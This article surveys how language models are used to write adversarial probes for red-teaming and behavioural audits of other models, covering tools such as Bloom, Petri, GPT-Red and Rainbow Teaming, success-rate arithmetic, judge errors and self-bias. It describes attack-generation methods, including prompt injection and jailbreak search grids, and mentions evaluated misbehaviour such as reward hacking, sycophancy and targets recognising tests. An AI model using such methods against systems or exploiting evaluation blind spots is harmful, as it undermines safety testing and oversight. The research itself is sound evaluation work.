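# Using language models to write adversarial tests for language models: circularity, rephrasing and human curation

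## What model-written probes are and how they are made

Red teaming is the practice of attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. Testers usually attack it by sending questions, instructions or whole conversations that might lead it to insult a user, give away private data or help with a crime. Behavioural evaluation overlaps with red teaming but focuses on how often a model does something, such as flattering its user or resisting shutdown, across many situations. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that red teaming can serve as an existence proof, a single example of an unforeseen failure, without measuring how often the failure occurs. Increasingly, though, testers report a number and use it to claim that one system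 is safer than another.

Both activities need test inputs, called probes, to give to the model under test, called the target. For years people wrote probes by hand, and these missed some failures. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022) gives the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft took down after hostile users provoked it into sending racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked the kind these users attempted.

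More human testers would help, but they are slow and expensive. *AART* (Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues, 2023) adds that the work tires people and exposes them to toxic material, and that it is hardest on testers from marginalised communities, whose experience makes them especially useful. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) notes that human exercises produce good examples of attacks, but far too few to train a more robust model. Tests also become outdated, for two reasons that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave when it introduced its test-writing tool Bloom in December 2025. Test questions leak into the training data of later models, and models improve until an old test no longer measures what its makers intended. Software that writes new probes on every run at least partly avoids the first problem and makes the second easier to fix.

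Model-written probes are now routine. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that it had used Petri, another of its tools, in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The UK's AI Security Institute made Petri a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of Anthropic's procedure, reports 2,300 test sessions per model, based on about 1,150 handwritten scenario descriptions.

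### From seed to verdict

Most systems follow the same steps, starting with a seed that sets out what to look for. The seed is an instruction, an example or an older prompt, usually written by a person. A language model, called the generator, turns the seed into probes, and the target replies to each one. A judge, which may be a person, a simple rule or another model, decides whether the reply shows the behaviour being tested for. The testers or their software then discard malformed probes, keep those that worked, and often feed them back to the generator as examples for another round.

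Bloom is a fairly typical example. A researcher writes a seed file that describes one behaviour, such as self-preservation, perhaps with some sample transcripts. One model reads the file and works out what to measure and why. A second model invents scenarios, each with a situation, a simulated user and standing instructions for the model being tested, and a third plays them out. A judge model scores every transcript from 0 to 10 for the presence of the behaviour, and 7 or more counts as a hit. Because the scenarios change from run to run, Anthropic asks users to cite any Bloom result with its seed.

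The choice of judge model and the filtering of transcripts can each change the result, even when the target model stays the same. Anthropic compared eleven judge models' scores with human scores on only 40 transcripts. The rank correlations (1 means an identical ordering) ranged from 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.23 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Bloom elicited the behaviour at a higher rate after the researchers removed transcripts that looked unrealistic or in which the target seemed to recognise a test.

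### Four ways to generate

The simplest method is for the tester to give a general-purpose model an instruction and sample from it as often as needed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, drew 100,000 queries from a single prompt this way. Radharapu and colleagues use a more structured method, in which developers choose dimensions such as the type of harm, the format of the request and the region of the world, a model lists entries under each, and the generator combines the entries into prompts.

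Reinforcement learning trains the generator itself, rewarding it whenever the judge flags the target's reply, so that it produces more of the attacks that earn rewards. According to *AutoPI* (2026), many of the strongest recent attack generators were trained this way. GPT‑Red, for instance, learned by playing against a population of defender models that were learning to resist it. It specialises in prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in an email, web page or file that the target will read. OpenAI reports that, on scenarios outside its training, GPT‑Red succeeded against GPT‑5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Generators this effective usually produce repetitive attacks. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) observed that earlier automated methods produced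 varied attacks or effective ones, but rarely both.

Evolutionary search has a model vary the prompts in a pool, tests the variants and keeps the good ones. *T-MAP* (2026) uses MAP-Elites, an algorithm that maintains an archive of strong, dissimilar solutions rather than a single best one. *EvoFlint* (2026) applies this idea to strategies for whole conversations, and names Rainbow Teaming, which built such an archive from single prompts, as its closest predecessor.

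An auditor is a generator that conducts the conversation itself. In Petri, as Anthropic described it in October 2025, the auditor reads a seed instruction, makes a plan, writes the target's standing instructions, plays the user, and invents the target's tools and the results they return. If a line of attack fails, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try another. In the first trial, Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions against 14 models. It cautioned that 111 scenarios are too few to explore many unusual behaviours and that current models have fundamental limits as auditors. In work from the summer of 2026, Anthropic researchers still thought up the scenarios for Petri to run and reviewed the transcripts by hand.

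### What the success rate measures

All these methods tend to end in one headline number, the success rate, meaning the share of probes whose replies the judge says show the behaviour. Let $q(x)$ be the chance that the generator writes probe $x$, and $f(x)$ the chance that the judge flags the target's reply to $x$. The expected success rate is then

$$S = \sum_x q(x)\, f(x)$$

where the sum runs over every probe that the generator could write. A tester who runs a few thousand probes and counts the flags is estimating $S$.

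The factor $f(x)$ mixes the target's conduct with the judge's mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues separate the two. If the target truly fails at a rate $\alpha$, the judge will on average report

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real failures that the judge catches and FPR the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. In their example two systems both fail half the time and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each, yet the reported rates come out at 46% and 60%, because the judge errs in different directions on the two. Low failure rates make false alarms more serious. Suppose a target fails on one probe in a hundred and the judge flags 3% of harmless replies: then about three flags in four are false.

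The number of attempts per probe also matters. Language models usually reply with some randomness, so the same probe can fail on one attempt and work on the next. Jones and colleagues measured the probability of success for individual queries and found many with a value above zero but below 1%. A probe that works 1% of the time will probably fail in a single trial, but Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that it has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 trials. A tester who counts a probe as successful if any of several attempts succeeds is therefore estimating a different quantity from $S$.

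The factor $q(x)$ deserves the most suspicion, because it comes from the generator and not from real use. If a target fails on 40% of questions about one topic and on nothing else, a generator that devotes half its probes to that topic will produce a success rate of 20%, while one that devotes 1% of its probes to it will produce 0.4%. Neither figure is the rate at which users would meet the failure, which depends on what they ask. Generators also cover topics unevenly. In the demonstration by Radharapu and colleagues, whose list of regions was meant to cover the globe, five place names made up 53.4% of the regions mentioned in the prompts. With an auditor, $q$ also depends on the target, because the target's replies shape the auditor's next message. Two targets that start from the same seed may therefore receive quite different probes.

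The same limit applies when no probe elicits the harm. Perez and colleagues wrote that testers then have evidence of low risk on the distribution of cases they tested. Readers can easily miss that qualification when a report gives the number without saying what generated the probes.

### The experiment of February 2022

Perez and colleagues, most of them at the AI laboratory DeepMind, tried to make a chatbot reply offensively. The chatbot ran on Gopher, DeepMind's language model with 280 billion parameters (the values that training adjusts). Gopher also wrote the test questions. Its prompt was "List of questions to ask someone:" followed by the numeral 1, and was zero-shot, meaning it contained no examples. A smaller Gopher model judged whether the replies were offensive. The team had trained it on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset, a collection of conversations in which paid people try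 to make chatbots misbehave.

The judge flagged 18,444 of the replies to half a million zero-shot questions (3.7%) as failures, although the prompt did not ask for provocative questions. In some failures the chatbot went along with a dubious premise, such as a day without rules or consequences, and in others it answered a personal question crudely. The team traced one joke about dyslexic people to the training data, where it occurs 546 times. Changing the prompt let the team test for other failures. When they had the generator ask for phone numbers, 3,206 of 100,000 replies contained one, and some were real helpline numbers given in the wrong context.

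The team then tried to make the questions more effective by using questions that had already caused failures as examples in the prompt, fine-tuning the generator on those questions, and finally training it by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. For comparison, they used 2,598 opening questions written by the paid human adversaries. Self-BLEU, in the table below, measures how much wording the questions share.

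| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | Questions themselves offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher 280B, zero-shot | 3.7% | 42.3 | 2.3% |
| Gopher 280B, earlier failures in the prompt | 7.7% | 44.3 | 7.1% |
| Gopher 280B, fine-tuned on failures | 8.7% | 49.8 | 9.0% |
| Gopher 280B, reinforcement learning, strong penalty | 13.9% | 51.8 | 13.5% |
| Gopher 280B, reinforcement learning, weak penalty | 42.3% | 84.4 | 18.9% |
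| Gopher 7B, earlier failures in the prompt, strongest setting | 13.4% | 33.7 | 36.1% |
| Paid human adversaries | 11.7% | 48.5 | 35.6% |

With the weak penalty, 78% of the generator's questions contained the word "invisible", in variants of "If you were invisible, what would you do?". The target and the judge had not changed, so the rise from 3.7% to 42.3% came entirely from a change in $q$.

In the main comparison, neither the model-written nor the human questions were better on both effectiveness and variety. Zero-shot questions were more varied than the human ones but much less effective, while reinforcement learning with the strong penalty produced questions that were slightly more effective but slightly less varied. In the appendix, a Gopher model forty times smaller, prompted with the most effective earlier failures, beat the human questions on both measures. One reason to discount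 this result is that self-BLEU, the measure of variety, captures shared words rather than shared ideas. Another is that the human adversaries had written their questions for other chatbots, whereas the stronger generators learned from the target model's own failures.

Perez and colleagues concluded that human and automated testing complement each other, partly because 37 of the 100 phrases most likely to mark an offensive reply never occur in the human dataset. They also noted that 36% of the human questions were themselves offensive, against at most 19% of the large generator's, and took this as a sign that human and automated tests target different failures. This second argument is weaker, since the small generator's rate also reached 36%.

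The experiment raised three questions that researchers have studied since. One is whether the probes are new or only rephrase others. The most effective generator mostly produced reworded questions about invisibility, so the number of its probes that succeeded is a poor guide to the number of weaknesses in the target.

Another question is whether the generator is neutral. Perez and colleagues saw an advantage in testing Gopher with Gopher, because they expected the target's problems to overlap with those the generator could find. This overlap is a worry for measurement. The generator, target and judge had a common source, which makes their agreement weak evidence. This condition is called circularity, and it can lead to self-bias, the advantage a model has on tests that it writes or marks itself.

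It also remained unclear what people must still do. A classifier that had matched human labels on 84.5% of utterances identified the 18,444 failures, and Perez and colleagues advised using a flawed classifier only to propose candidates for others to confirm. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026), which checked whether models keep to their documented behaviour when the wording of a prompt varies, shows how much confirmation can matter. Its automated judgments produced 312 apparent failures, of which 19 remained after human validation.

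## Choosing the model that writes the probes

Perez and colleagues tested Gopher with questions that Gopher had written, hoping that the shared origin would help them find failures. The same choice can distort the result when a tester wants to report a number. A generator related to the target or the judge can give one model an advantage over others on the same test. Every generator also has habits, such as a political slant or a reluctance to write about certain crimes, that shape the probes whatever the target is. Switching to an unrelated generator removes any advantage that comes from the relation, but the new generator has habits too.

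Some testers use one developer's models for every role. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), a paper on predicting a model's misbehaviour from its training data, used Petri with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as both auditor and judge, and versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the targets.

### Telling self-bias from an easy test

Suppose model A scores 80 out of 100 on a test it wrote and averages 71 on tests its rivals wrote. Part of this 9-point gap may be because A's test is easier. If the other models average 4 points higher on A's test than on the other tests they didn't write, A's test is about 4 points easier, which leaves about 5 points of self-bias.

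Two studies from 2025 make this correction in different ways. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, compare ranks instead of scores, so that results stay comparable when quality measures use different scales. Ranks also take care of an easy test, as long as it raises every model's score without changing their order. They define the self-bias of model $A$ as

$$\text{bias}_A = r_A(A) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B \neq A} r_B(A)$$

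where $r_B(A)$ is the average rank of model $A$ on the benchmark that model $B$ runs, and $n$ is the number of models. Rank 1 is the best, so a negative value means that a model does better on its own benchmark than on its rivals'.

Xu and colleagues used translation for their main experiment. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of four languages (Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo). The researchers chose these languages because the models translate common ones almost perfectly, which leaves little difference to measure. All three models translated all the texts into English, and the model that had written a text also scored its translations. Claude Opus 4 had an average rank of 1.12 on the benchmark it wrote and scored itself. Its average ranks on Gemini's and GPT-4.1's benchmarks were 1.56 and 1.78, with a mean of 1.67, so its self-bias was 1.12 − 1.67 = −0.55.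 Each of the three models came first on its own benchmark.

Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with an independent translation-scoring program, MetricX-QE, as the marker to separate the effect of writing the test from the effect of marking it.

| Model | Self-bias when it only writes the test | Self-bias when it writes and marks the test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.124 | −0.261 |
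| GPT-4.1 | −0.239 | −0.294 |
| Claude Opus 4 | −0.093 | −0.550 |

Marking added to the advantage of all three models, and for Claude Opus 4 it made up most of the total. But the two components do not simply add up. When the models marked translations of texts that people had written, GPT-4.1's self-bias was −0.44, larger than when it both wrote the texts and marked the translations. The measure also has no outside standard of quality. It compares the scores each model gives itself with the scores it gets from only two other models, which may have biases of their own.

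Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, use a human-written test as the standard. They correct for difficulty by dividing a model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models on the same test:

$$B(A) = \frac{\text{acc}_A(\text{own test})}{\text{acc}_{\text{ref}}(\text{own test})} - \frac{\text{acc}_A(\text{human test})}{\text{acc}_{\text{ref}}(\text{human test})}$$

Yuan and colleagues had seven models write questions and answer keys modelled on two human benchmarks. The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. A self-bias of 0.10 means that a model with exactly average accuracy on the human test scores 10% above average on its own test. Some models did worse on nearly all the model-written tests than on the human one. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to contamination of those models' training data with the human questions,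 which inflated their scores on the human test. A human-written test is therefore not necessarily a neutral baseline.

### Where the advantage comes from

Yuan and colleagues split self-bias into three parts by changing one ingredient of the test at a time. To measure the effect of style, they had each model reword human questions. For subject matter, they kept the model's own questions but had OpenAI's o3-mini, standing in for human annotators, reword and answer them. For errors in the answer key, they kept the human questions and had the model supply the answers. Wrong keys contributed most, accounting for 67% of the combined effect in mathematics and 80% in language understanding, followed by subject matter and then style. This happens because a model that gets an answer wrong when it writes the key tends to make the same mistake when it takes the test, so the mistake is scored as correct.

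Adversarial probes have no answer key, so the judge decides which replies are bad. If the judge and the target share a mistaken idea of what is harmless, the judge will pass the bad replies that the target is most likely to give. This suggests that a tester who suspects circularity should check the judge before the generator. A judge from the same developer as the target may not be independent enough. *Play Favorites* (2025), a statistical study of models as judges, found that Claude and GPT judges tended to give higher scores to other models in their own family. The judges differed considerably in how they scored their own outputs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the GPT models favoured theirs, two weaker Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B marked its own down.

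Some of the advantage remained when MetricX-QE scored the translations, so errors in marking cannot explain all of it. Xu and colleagues attribute the remainder to low diversity in what each model writes. Their prompt asked for varied topics, lengths and styles, yet one model's texts on different topics resembled each other more than they resembled the other models' texts. Heavily repeated phrases appeared in 22% of Gemini's texts, 6% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's. A model also translated its own repetitive texts better than the other models did. This explanation fits the table above, where Claude, whose texts varied most, gained least from writing the test.

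They then tested the explanation by selecting the 50 most similar and the 50 least similar of each model's 200 texts. With MetricX-QE as the marker, the more varied selection reduced self-bias from −0.240 to −0.170 for Gemini and from −0.296 to −0.195 for GPT-4.1. For Claude it went from −0.205 to slightly above zero. To filter this way, a tester has to generate about four times as many texts as the test needs. Filtering also does little to reduce bias from the judge. When the models marked the translations themselves, it made no significant difference for GPT-4.1.

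Models' self-bias shrinks in languages they know well, where they write more varied text. When the source texts were in English, no model's self-bias exceeded 0.15 in either direction. Xu and colleagues also tried open-ended chatbot prompts. They describe self-bias in English as near zero, which fits Gemini (−0.018) and Claude (0.005) but not GPT-4.1, which had a self-bias of −0.205 in English and −0.218 in Bemba.

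Probes can lack diversity even when they are written in English. Perez and colleagues trained an English-language generator with a weak penalty, and 78% of its questions were about invisibility. Neither 2025 study addresses whether this kind of repetition also produces self-bias, since neither used adversarial probes.

Another possible remedy is to have a second model reword the probes so that they are no longer in the target's own style. When Yuan and colleagues had their generators paraphrase one another's questions at random, self-bias fell from 0.121 to 0.107 in mathematics but did not fall in commonsense reasoning. This is unsurprising if style is the smallest of the three parts. Xu and colleagues object that the rewriter may introduce its own biases. The tester would then have replaced one model's influence with another's, and might unknowingly favour a different target.

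*From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) reports no advantage of this kind. The study had models write problems about spotting anomalies in a text, then compared the accuracy of models from the generator's family with that of all other models. The generator's family scored 0.53 points lower on GPT's problems, 0.24 lower on Gemini's and 2.00 higher on Claude's. But the comparison does not correct for ability, so a weak family with a real advantage on its own problems could also show a gap near zero. For the same reason, model A's raw gap of 9 points could not be read as self-bias before the correction.

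### The generator's own habits

A generator unrelated to the target can still change the result. Bloom is useful for studying this because users can assign a different model to each stage.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) has four stages, called understanding, ideation, rollout and judgment. The understanding stage produces an explanation of the behaviour, which Bloom passes to the later stages, partly to prevent refusals. The ideation stage generates the scenarios, and a diversity setting controls how many are separate ideas and how many are variations. The rollout stage acts them out with the target.

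Gupta and colleagues first varied the ideation model. They asked Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Kimi K2 to each write 100 single-turn questions to test a target for political bias, and had another model classify the questions. The four models covered much the same range of topics but differed in slant. Almost all of GPT-5's questions were neutral. Grok 4 wrote more questions with a strong Democratic slant than any of the others, while Kimi K2 wrote significantly more with a conservative slant. Claude and Grok mostly asked for opinions, and GPT-5 and Kimi mostly asked about policy.

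The generator's settings also affected its questions. When Claude Opus 4.1 could search the web and was encouraged to look at the two main US parties' websites, its questions became mostly neutral and heavily focused on policy. Giving it two politically charged examples, one from each side, made its questions more charged in both directions. In the success-rate formula, each of these changes alters $q$, the chance that the generator writes a given probe. A target that is biased only when a user takes a strong position would look fairly neutral on GPT-5's questions and less neutral on Grok's.

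The second swap changed only the rollout model. Gupta and colleagues used three "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately alter to show a particular trait. One had instructions to become steadily more cheerful during a conversation. Four rollout models acted out the same 50 scenarios with the altered model and with the unaltered baseline, and Claude Opus 4.1 judged all the transcripts. With GPT-5 as the rollout model, the cheerful model scored only about 1 point higher than the baseline on the 10-point scale, compared with about 6 points higher with the other rollout models. A tester who had used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the alteration had almost no effect.

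Claude Opus 4.1 was the best of the four at separating altered models from their baselines. That result calls for caution because Opus 4.1 had also written the scenarios and judged the transcripts, and the targets were Claude models. It also does not show that GPT-5 is a poor auditor in general. Gupta and colleagues had the impression that GPT-5 was better at simulating complex technical environments, such as coding tasks, while Opus 4.1 was better at drawing out behaviour in conversation.

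More recent models differ in the same way. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to test coding agents, with GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 as auditors. They averaged the scores of three judge models from developers that had made none of the auditors or targets. Reward hacking here means using an unintended workaround on an impossible coding task, and sycophancy means supporting a bad code change when the user insists. Each figure in the table is the average of 20 audits, on a scale from 1 to 10 where higher means more of the behaviour.

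| Behaviour | Target | GPT-5.6 Sol as auditor | Grok 4.5 as auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.68 | 3.85 |
| Reward hacking | Grok 4.5 | 1.70 | 4.78 |
| Sycophancy | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5.70 | 7.40 |
| Sycophancy | Grok 4.5 | 3.35 | 2.35 |

The scores for reward hacking more than doubled when Grok was the auditor. Grok was also a target, so the table gives a rough indication of how self-bias might work in an adversarial test. A generator may steer towards situations it handles well, which would make its own model look safer. It may also find the target's weaknesses more easily because it shares them, as Perez and colleagues expected of Gopher. Compared with GPT-5.6, Grok found 3.1 points more reward hacking in itself and 2.2 points more in DeepSeek. For sycophancy, it found 1.0 point less in itself and 1.7 points more in DeepSeek. The apparent self-bias is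 in opposite directions for the two behaviours, and with 20 audits per cell either pattern could be due to chance.

Some of the difference between auditors may come from what they know about the behaviour rather than from any lasting disposition. Slater and colleagues gave the auditors the abstract of an existing reward-hacking benchmark and transcripts of the target working through that benchmark. GPT-5.6's average score for Grok rose from 1.70 to 6.12. In a follow-up, the abstract alone produced most of the increase. The effect disappeared when they used another team's description of reward hacking, so better instructions do not reliably make up for the choice of auditor.

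### When the generator refuses

Developers train models to decline harmful requests, so the generator may refuse to write an attack. If the tester mistakenly counts these refusals as cases in which the target behaved well, the target appears safer than it is. When the generator refuses a share $r$ of the seeds, the reported attack success rate falls from $S$ to $(1-r)S$. With a refusal rate of 40%, a target that fails on 30% of the probes it receives appears to fail on 18%. Leaving out the refused seeds corrects the arithmetic, but the remaining seeds probably underrepresent the most harmful topics, since the generator is most likely to refuse those.

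In *ANCHOR*, Song and Qi (2026) tested whether software agents would help a user commit crimes drawn from US court records. They trained a model, the auditor, to play the malicious user. The same model without that training refused to write a harmful plan in all ten cases, and the target agent completed none of the tasks. With the trained auditor, the same target completed all ten. Song and Qi argue that tests using auditors with ordinary safety training may therefore understate the worst risks.

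Refusals can also limit which comparisons a study can make. Slater and colleagues left GPT-5.6 out of their analysis of harmful compliance because OpenAI's service flagged its requests during those tests as a possible cybersecurity risk. Their results for this behaviour therefore come only from Grok, which they had chosen as an example of a model with fewer guardrails. The refusals did not occur when the auditor had a real codebase to work from. Slater and colleagues suspect that, with the codebase, GPT-5.6 could skip the reasoning step that triggered the safeguard. They also had to replace their first judge, Claude Sonnet 5, because it refused too often.

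A failed request can be mistaken for a refusal. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 400 runs in which four models tried to break into a deliberately vulnerable system. The instructions described the work as authorised security testing, and no model refused on grounds of content. The absence of refusals may not carry over to requests for hateful or violent material, because the runs attacked software rather than a language model. An earlier draft of the paper gave Claude Sonnet a refusal rate of 42%, but a check of the records showed that all 91 supposed refusals were capacity failures in Anthropic's service. The same mistake could happen in any automated test, because a pipeline that receives no usable text may record a crash and a refusal in the same way.

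### When the choice matters

The best evidence that the choice can matter little comes from *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026), an extension of Bloom that adds two techniques to the rollout stage. In the first, the auditor revises its strategy after seeing how earlier conversations scored. The second shifts the target's choice of words towards those it would use if instructed to show the behaviour. Skapars and Manino tested how much the second technique depends on the auditor, using a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, as the target and encouragement of self-harm as the behaviour. "Behaviour presence" is the judge's average score as a percentage.

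Behaviour presence was 99.5% with Google's Gemma 4 as both generator and judge, 97.7% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the probes and Gemma judged, 96.0% with those roles reversed, and 89.6% with Claude in both roles. Skapars and Manino conclude that the two models are interchangeable. There is no sign in these figures that a judge favours conversations it helped to write, as Claude gave its own transcripts the lowest scores.

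However, this test is narrow. It covers one target and one behaviour, and the method already succeeds almost every time, so a different generator has little room to do better. The technique also works directly on the target's replies, so the wording of the probes probably matters less than in an ordinary test. Skapars and Manino also had Claude judge the transcripts of weaker methods, and those scores changed more. One method's score fell from 64.7% to 44.9% and another's from 66.2% to 55.4%, on the same transcripts. They did not report changing the generator for those methods, where it would probably matter most.

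A weak elicitation method can also create differences between targets that a stronger one removes. Under the ordinary version of Bloom, Qwen3.5-4B looked more than 30 percentage points safer than Llama-3.2-3B on self-harm encouragement. With both of Skapars and Manino's techniques, the two models scored 100.0% and 99.9%. The same model generated the probes in both cases, but the effect resembles GPT-5's failure to elicit the cheerful trait. When the auditor does not push hard enough, the score depends as much on how easily a target gives in as on what it is capable of doing.

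Self-bias distorts a comparison most when the generator is one of the models being compared and the others are of similar quality. Xu and colleagues got the same ranking of three weaker open models whether they used Gemini, GPT-4.1 or Claude, because the differences in quality were large enough to outweigh most of the bias. The ranking of Gemini, GPT-4.1 and Claude themselves changed depending on which of the three was used.

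Comparisons between versions of the same model are safer too. *Alignment Forecasting* gave every fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1 the same seeds as the original and reported the difference in score. If GPT-5.5 is equally lenient towards all the versions, the leniency cancels out. It would not cancel out if fine-tuning had made some versions more like GPT-5.5 than others, for example because their training data included text that GPT-5.5 had written. The comparison also doesn't help a tester who wants to know how often a single model fails, because any bias in the generator or judge then remains in the measured failure rate.

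### Using several generators

Slater and colleagues recommend trying out several auditor models before a full study. A more ambitious approach is to use several generators in the study itself, which was by far the most effective remedy for self-bias that Yuan and colleagues tested. In mathematics, their three corrections to individual questions (a shared list of topics, paraphrasing by other models and a check of the answer key against other models' answers) together reduced self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Pooling the questions of several generators reduced it to 0.022, and giving more weight to generators whose results agreed with the pool reduced it to 0.014. The whole procedure used about 30% more tokens.

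The number of generators also mattered. With equal weights, self-bias fell from 0.031 with three generators to 0.008 with seven. Much of this is dilution, since each model writes a smaller share of the test. A model with a self-bias of 0.10 on its own questions has an advantage of about 0.033 on the whole test if it wrote one third of the questions, and about 0.014 if it wrote one seventh. The correlation with the human-written benchmark also rose, from 0.909 to 0.937.

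Using several generators dilutes the quirks of each one but not the mistakes they all share, and models from different developers share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both had answered incorrectly. In a set of 71 models, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the wrong answers. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement above chance is expected, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But the rate of agreement varied between pairs, and having the same developer explained only part of that variation.

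In the smaller set, a shared developer raised agreement by about 2 percentage points. Accuracy had a much larger effect. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often. In the larger set the two effects were closer, at about 7 and 5 points. The strongest models, which testers are most likely to choose as generators and judges, may therefore be among the least independent of one another. Kim and colleagues also found that a model judging weaker models overstates their accuracy, because it accepts wrong answers it would have given itself. This overstatement was especially large for models from the judge's own developer.

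*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found even closer agreement in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, while those of human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. A standard formula shows what this means for a tester who averages several models. If $n$ sources have equally large errors and each pair has a correlation of $\rho$, their average is as precise as that of

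$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent sources. With three models and the average correlation of 0.77, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is about 1.2. Adding more models of the same kind could never raise it above 1.3. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 would be worth about 2.1 independent forecasters.

These figures apply most directly to panels of judges, because both studies measured answers to fixed questions. Generators may well vary more in the questions they write than in the answers they give. The political questions in the Bloom experiment differed considerably from one developer's model to the next. A second generator is therefore worth having for finding unknown failures, even if it makes many of the same mistakes as the first, because any new failure it finds is useful.

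Measurement is harder, because the tester has to decide how to combine the results. For reward hacking in DeepSeek V4 Flash, one auditor reported a score of 1.7 and the other 3.9. Publishing results separately for each generator shows this disagreement, which the average of about 2.8 does not. A tester can also remove the test-writing component of self-bias by leaving out, for each target, the probes written by its own developer's models. The targets then no longer face the same test, so comparing them requires the same correction for difficulty as in the example of model A.

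## Evolving new probes from old ones

A generator model seldom has to write each probe from scratch. It can adapt one that has worked, because an approach that gets a target to help with one crime will often work for another after small changes. In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) built a search method on this idea and compared it with writing every probe afresh. When they searched for trivia questions that a small Llama 2 model would get wrong, reusing earlier questions raised the average effectiveness score from 0.79 to 0.91. The questions also shared less wording (a self-BLEU of 0.50 instead of 0.60), so reuse does not have to produce copies, though it easily does unless the procedure prevents it.

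### How Rainbow Teaming works

Rainbow Teaming keeps its probes in a grid. In the main safety experiments, one side of the grid listed ten risk categories, such as criminal planning and self-harm, and the other listed ten attack styles, such as role play and misspellings. Each of the 100 cells holds the best probe found so far for its combination. Once the grid has some first probes in it, the search repeats these steps:

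1. Pick a parent at random from the grid, and separately pick a cell for its child, favouring cells whose current probes are weak.
2. Have a language model rewrite the parent twice, first to fit the new cell's risk category and then to fit its attack style.
3. Discard the child if its wording is too close to the parent's.
4. Send the child to the target, and have a judge model compare the reply with the reply to the incumbent, the probe already in that cell.
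5. Keep whichever probe drew the more harmful reply.

After 2,000 rounds against Llama 2-chat 7B, GPT-4 classed the replies to about 92% of the probes in the grid as unsafe. The figure for Mistral 7B was 98%.

Several of these steps favour repetition. Parents come only from surviving probes, so one effective probe can have descendants all over the grid. The model that rewrites a parent may change the crime and the style and leave the rest unchanged. The judge evaluates only the replies, so a near-copy of a probe from a neighbouring cell will beat a more original but less effective probe.

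The third step, a filter, is meant to counteract this, and Samvelyan and colleagues measured its effect by leaving it out. The success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but self-BLEU rose from 0.42 to 0.79, and they warn that the grid can then fill with probes that differ only in the crime they name. A tester who looked only at the success rate would have preferred the version without the filter. The filter discarded about 24% of the children, but it compares each child only with its own parent, so two children of the same parent can still resemble each other.

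The cell labels may also be inaccurate. The search picks a cell first and then asks for a probe to fit it, so no classifier checks that the child has the requested style. A full grid therefore shows that the generator received 100 different instructions, but these may have produced fewer than 100 kinds of attack.

One result suggests that separate runs of the search produce much the same material. Samvelyan and colleagues trained Llama 2-chat 7B to refuse the probes from 12 grids, then tested it on 300 probes from three other grids. The probes' success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they ran the search again on the retrained model, the new probes succeeded 39% of the time. The model had not trained on the 300 held-out probes, yet they made it look much safer than it was.

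### Who chooses the axes

People choose the features that define the grid, and the categories within each feature, before the search begins. Samvelyan and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method. The search can find a better role-play probe about self-harm, but it cannot add a column for an approach that nobody listed. If it finds such an approach by chance, it stores the probe under one of the existing categories.

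Filling the grid does not cover all the possibilities. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) used a similar search to find wrong solutions that fool models trained to grade mathematical reasoning, and cautions that a five-by-five grid does not cover the space of such texts. A worst-case guarantee would need a measure of distance between attacks and a limit on how far any possible attack can be from one already tested.

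Later methods changed much of the search but kept the predefined axes. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) removed the limit of one probe per cell. Its generator writes 20 child probes at a time, a judge model estimates the probability that the reply to each is unsafe, and the method keeps every child whose reply scores above 0.6. Against Ministral 8B, it produced an average of 10,418 probes, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming, and both sets had a diversity score of 0.84.

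Self-BLEU takes a long time to compute for large sets, so Dang and colleagues calculated diversity for a version of RainbowPlus that keeps only the best probe in each cell. The score of 0.84 therefore describes at most 100 probes and does not show how many of the 10,418 are variations on one another.

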